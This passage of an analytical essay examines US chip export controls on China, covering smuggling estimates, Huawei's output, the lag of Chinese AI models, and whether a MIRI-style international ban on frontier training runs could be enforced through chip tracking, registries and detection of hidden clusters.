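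Running a model on Huawei chips does not show how the developer trained it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, ran V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s for its own evaluation. If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells inside China, the model is evidence of smuggling and of continued dependence on Nvidia. If it rented them abroad, it may not have broken any rule that applied at the time. If it used Huawei chips to train V4, China's domestic industry can support training close to the frontier, which would be much worse for the controls. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

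### How short of computing power is China?

There is little doubt that China is short of AI computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

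Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Since Huawei's chips are also much weaker, the difference in computing power is far larger:

880,000 H100e ÷ 23 million H100e ≈ 3.8 per cent

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and about a third rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Even if smugglers supplied ten times as much as China's domestic supply that year, Huawei's output would rise to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

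The shortage also seems to show in how much compute Chinese developers use to train their models. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only about a quarter more than DeepSeek's V3 had taken a year earlier. GLM-4.6, from another Chinese developer, took 4.4 × 10^24. Meanwhile xAI went from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 by a speculative estimate. Chinese models still improved a good deal over that year, so their developers were getting better results from training runs of roughly the same size. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at perhaps 1.5 × 10^25, is an exception, which suggests that the largest Chinese companies could do larger training runs when they chose to.

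### Did the controls build up China's chip industry?

Huang and others argue that the controls will backfire by giving China a reason to replace American chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese manufacturers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 per cent (*Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*). Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, links tighter controls to faster Chinese chip production and says that scarcity probably encouraged much of the efficiency work in Chinese models (*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*).

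China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips, so one would expect a correlation even if the controls had little influence. Beijing's obstruction of H200 imports suggests that it would have promoted domestic chips even without the controls.

The controls include two policies with opposite effects on Huawei. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which has probably sped up the Chinese industry's development. Restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make, and have so far kept the industry small. Without advanced lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that his concerns about the controls had eased, and said he was leading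 more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips this year, which is small next to Nvidia's output but more than 40 per cent of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. Domestic chips are therefore already shortening whatever delay the controls cause. They could matter more now that the United States has also restricted rented chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the tighter rules were cutting Chinese access in the short term while adding to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips.

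### How far behind are Chinese models?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months in Epoch's index, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap looked more like two months. I trust CAISI's figure more because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but on a private test of moving software between programming languages it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78.

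Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap look smaller in July 2026, when it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, estimated the new gap at three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. In tests by the British and American governments, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Overall, the 2026 estimates suggest a gap of roughly four to eight months, and a wider one on some difficult tasks.

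### Why the lag does not measure the controls

It is tempting to credit the controls with the whole lag. A rough calculation even seems to support this. CSIS cites Epoch estimates that computing resources for AI grow 4.6-fold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient, so the two together grow nearly fourteenfold. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China. At that rate of growth, a country with 7.2 times less would reach any given level later by:

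log(7.2) ÷ log(13.8) ≈ 0.75 years, or nine months

That is close to the lag that Epoch and CAISI measured. The calculation is crude, because it treats each country as a single developer and assumes that both are equally efficient, but the result makes it plausible that the shortage of computing power explains much of the lag. It doesn't show that the controls explain the shortage, because American companies also have more money to spend on chips. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In 2026 Beijing was also turning chips away.

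The lag is shorter than the chip gap would suggest partly because Chinese developers can learn from published American research and train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation can help a developer keep up on public tests with less computing power, so a short lag might reflect successful copying rather than weak controls.

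The same measured lag is consistent with very different effects of the controls. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind. The controls added two months if the models would otherwise have been six months behind, and all eight if they would have been level. The controls might even have shortened the lag if scarcity pushed Chinese engineers into discoveries they would not otherwise have made.

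A steady lag of seven or eight months could mean either that the controls did little or that they prevented Chinese companies from catching up. Comparing the lag before and after the controls would help distinguish these explanations, but Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule took effect. The controls also did not start to constrain Chinese companies on a single date, since DeepSeek was still training on H800s at the end of 2024.

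## Does the record show that a ban on frontier AI would hold or leak?

Washington designed the chip controls to hold back one country, while a frontier AI ban would forbid certain training runs wherever it applied, including in the countries that wrote it. Using the record of the controls to forecast whether a ban would hold therefore requires several extra assumptions. Many of the people who supply the evidence never make that forecast. Epoch AI and CNAS estimated how many chips smugglers moved, and CNAS used its estimate to argue for better enforcement of the existing rules. Most of the arguments that apply these estimates to a ban come from other people.

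### The argument that a ban would leak

The argument has five premises:

1. The chip controls leaked on a large scale.
2. They leaked because people wanted computing power enough to break the law for it.
3. A ban would give people at least as strong a reason to cheat.
4. The authorities enforcing a ban would do no better than BIS has done.
5. Cheats would need fewer chips every year.

Even at the low end of Epoch's range, enough chips were smuggled that the export controls would count as a failure if their goal was to deny access to the chips.

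The incentive to smuggle was also real, but it may not carry over to a ban on frontier AI. Smugglers in China sold to many companies that ordered a few hundred chips at a time, and many of those buyers presumably wanted the chips for ordinary work. A ban on very large training runs could let them use chips lawfully, and smugglers would then lose much of their business. The remaining buyers, those set on training forbidden systems, would be fewer, but some might be governments, which can pay far more than a company buying 300 chips.

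Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause in AI development, predicted in 2023 that a pause would lead to illegal labs, which would operate in countries that had paused and train models remotely on hardware in countries that had not. Belrose also expected enforcement to get harder as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. Chinese companies later did something similar to what Belrose predicted when they rented restricted chips in Malaysia, though the prediction was not based on the record of the chip controls, which were only about a year old at the time.

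Those rentals only partly resemble what Belrose predicted. They were mostly lawful until November 2026, so they show companies using a gap in the rules, while Belrose was predicting crime. Belrose also assumed that a pause would cover only some countries, because each government would gain so much by staying out or by signing and then cheating. The prediction is therefore a serious objection to a ban that only Western countries adopt, but a much weaker one to a ban that covers every country with large data centres, because an illegal lab would have few places left to rent computing power.

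BIS sets a low standard for enforcement because it polices every kind of export on a small budget. A government that thought AI might kill its citizens would surely spend more. It is unclear how much that would help, because the staged inspections alleged in the Supermicro case might have fooled extra inspectors too.

Falling compute needs are the hardest part of the argument to answer. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a system that now takes 10,000 chips to train in a given time will take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Customs enforcement can't change that, so the most ambitious proposals for a ban restrict research as well as chips.

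### The argument that a ban would hold

One such proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that believes superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

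The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first see the code and data. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place or on one fast network would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility.

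The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies on the same chokepoints as the export controls. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Members would refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty, and Scher and colleagues cite the US controls as an especially relevant precedent for this. Violators would face sanctions first. If those failed, members could disrupt the violator's project by other means, which the team later wrote could include destroying data centres.

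They write that past agreements show a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". The chip controls clearly show at least that restrictions can be put into effect, because the US government persuaded or compelled companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to refuse Chinese customers.

People who cite the controls as proof that a ban would work must assume that inspectors could track nearly all new chips, and Huawei's success in getting processors from TSMC is evidence against that. A treaty might have prevented that leak, since inspectors would follow the processors to a data centre instead of trusting what the customer says about itself. But inspectors would also need access to Huawei's Chinese suppliers, which American officials don't have today.

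China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Supporters also cite this as evidence that controlling hardware has large effects, but the export controls are only one of several causes.

### What changes if China helps to enforce the rules

The US can't enforce its controls inside China, so dealers there can sell smuggled chips openly. If China joined a treaty and meant to keep it, its police could easily find those dealers, since American reporters have already found them.

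When Beijing wanted to keep H200 chips out, its customs officers blocked nearly all of them for most of 2026. This may be the best evidence in the record that restrictions can be enforced, and it comes from the country the US controls were aimed at. It is far from conclusive, because the would-be importers were mostly large internet companies that depend on the government's goodwill, rather than smugglers, who don't apply for import licences.

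A treaty would also have to deal with cheating by the Chinese or American government itself, which the export controls don't test. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume the other is hiding chips. They propose short-notice inspections, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protections, along with each side's own intelligence gathering. Arms control treaties have used similar methods, but no country has yet tried them on AI data centres.

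A ban would be much less likely to hold without China. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is close to the lag that Epoch and CAISI measured. Beijing also shows little sign of welcoming American chip rules, and in July it denounced three proposed export-control measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China later joined a treaty, it might be reluctant to adopt tracking tools that Washington first built to use against it.

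The two kinds of restriction can also tolerate very different amounts of leakage. Export controls are meant to preserve a lead, so they may be achieving most of their aim if the United States still has several times China's computing power despite the smuggling. A ban meant to prevent superintelligence could fail because of a single project, and Scher and colleagues say that this "cannot be allowed to happen even once". By their standard, a ban that leaked as much as the chip controls would be a disaster. A ban meant only to buy a few years for safety research could survive some cheating, as long as the cheaters progressed slowly.

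A restriction can also end because the government loosens it. Washington loosened its chip controls when it approved the H200 for sale to China, which let buyers there get the chip without smuggling. The commercial pressure behind that decision would also apply to a ban, probably more strongly, because a ban would cost American developers their own business as well as some exports.

The MIRI treaty is designed to make leaving difficult. A country that withdrew would have to spend a year helping to neutralise its large clusters, and would still face action if it then raced towards superintelligence. The United States and China could each veto permanent changes to the limits, so no government could permanently relax them alone, but the vetoes would not prevent a joint decision to do so.

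### How much could a hidden cluster do?

The time a hidden cluster needs to reach MIRI's cap depends on the number of chips and how fast they work. Averaged over all of its chip-hours, DeepSeek's V3 run managed about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip. At that speed 10,000 chips would take:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 3.3 × 10^14) ≈ 303,000 seconds, or 3.5 days

Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their maximum 8-bit speed, about three times as fast as DeepSeek managed. They also give a schedule for finding clusters once a treaty takes effect:

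| Chips in the cluster (H100e) | Time to 10^24 FLOP at V3's speed | Time at MIRI's assumed speed | MIRI's deadline for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 35 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | About a year | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 6 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines are closely matched to the training times. If authorities kept to the schedule, they would reach most clusters shortly before the owners could finish a forbidden run, even at the faster speed.

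*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July study from the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how well each enforcement method works as the forbidden cluster gets smaller. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring known data centres both remained fairly effective, but finding hidden data centres did not, and it became much harder when the cluster was smaller than the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips.

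Large clusters are easier to detect than small ones, mostly because of their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on such a small building. At 1,000 H100e, the equipment resembles what sits on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container. Power records are also less useful for finding small clusters. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect, but millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much electricity as a 100-chip cluster.

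Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10,000 figure from a single open-source test, in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide those data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape notice if someone tried to hide it.

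So a cluster near the limit of detection could break the treaty's cap in half a week. That sounds fatal, but the cap is deliberately low, and crossing it would produce something smaller than a model DeepSeek released in 2024. A run as large as the one Epoch tentatively estimates for Grok 4 would take the same cluster much longer:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 3.3 × 10^14) ≈ 1.5 × 10^8 seconds, or 4.8 years

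This gives inspectors, whistleblowers and spies years to find a hidden cluster. But if efficiency kept tripling each year, within two years an equally capable model would take only a little over six months to train. The danger from hidden clusters therefore depends heavily on whether a ban can slow research, which chip limits alone would not do. MIRI's team cites early work suggesting that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The team proposes outlawing such research and monitoring the people able to do it, but has not yet defined precisely what to outlaw.

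A higher cap would be harder for a small cluster to exceed. Koopmanschap and Barten also compare proposals that set the cap at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. At V3's speed, 10,000 chips would need nearly ten years to reach 10^27. But a higher cap would also let everyone lawfully train much more capable systems.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China and how many would escape monitoring under the treaty overlap, but they measure different things. Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. These chips crossed a border in breach of American law, and many now sit in data centres whose owners would have to declare them if China joined the treaty. A member of MIRI's team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, meaning chips anywhere in the world that stay hidden after governments have searched for them.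 That guess would include a lawfully bought H100 that its owner hides in Texas, but not a smuggled one that Beijing registers.

The total number of hidden chips also matters less than how many are in one place. Half a million H100e split into separate groups of 16 would make about 31,000 groups, and each group would need six years to reach the cap at V3's speed, while 10,000 H100e in one building would need three and a half days.

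### Location checks and chip registries

Much of the evasion so far has depended on sellers losing track of chips after delivery, and the most direct remedy is to check the chips' location remotely. In one design, a server in a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply and would fail the check. A smuggler would have to extract the secret key or block the check, and blocking it would work only if nobody investigated the missing reply.

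The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require something of this kind for exported AI chips. Signals from the chip would satisfy the draft, but so could inspections or statements from the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him that chip tracking was feasible, though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

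The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the allegations in the Supermicro case suggest the worry is justified.

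None of this is law yet. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would make it harder for a president to loosen the rules alone, at least for that period. The act would still allow H200 sales case by case.

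If the Chip Security Act passes, it will help enforce export controls more than it would help enforce a ban. It covers chips that leave the United States, while a ban would also have to cover the larger number that stay. Existing chips would need new firmware (the software built into the hardware), and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install it. They cite an estimate that security features able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years to develop. A location check can't show what a chip is being used for, so a ban would need some other way to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use.

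Registries would cover chips at home as well as abroad. Under the MIRI treaty, each country would have 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100e, with its location and serial numbers where available. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some kind of chip registry, but an international one remains a proposal. Inspectors could use such a registry to notice when a declared chip went missing, but they would still have to find undeclared clusters.
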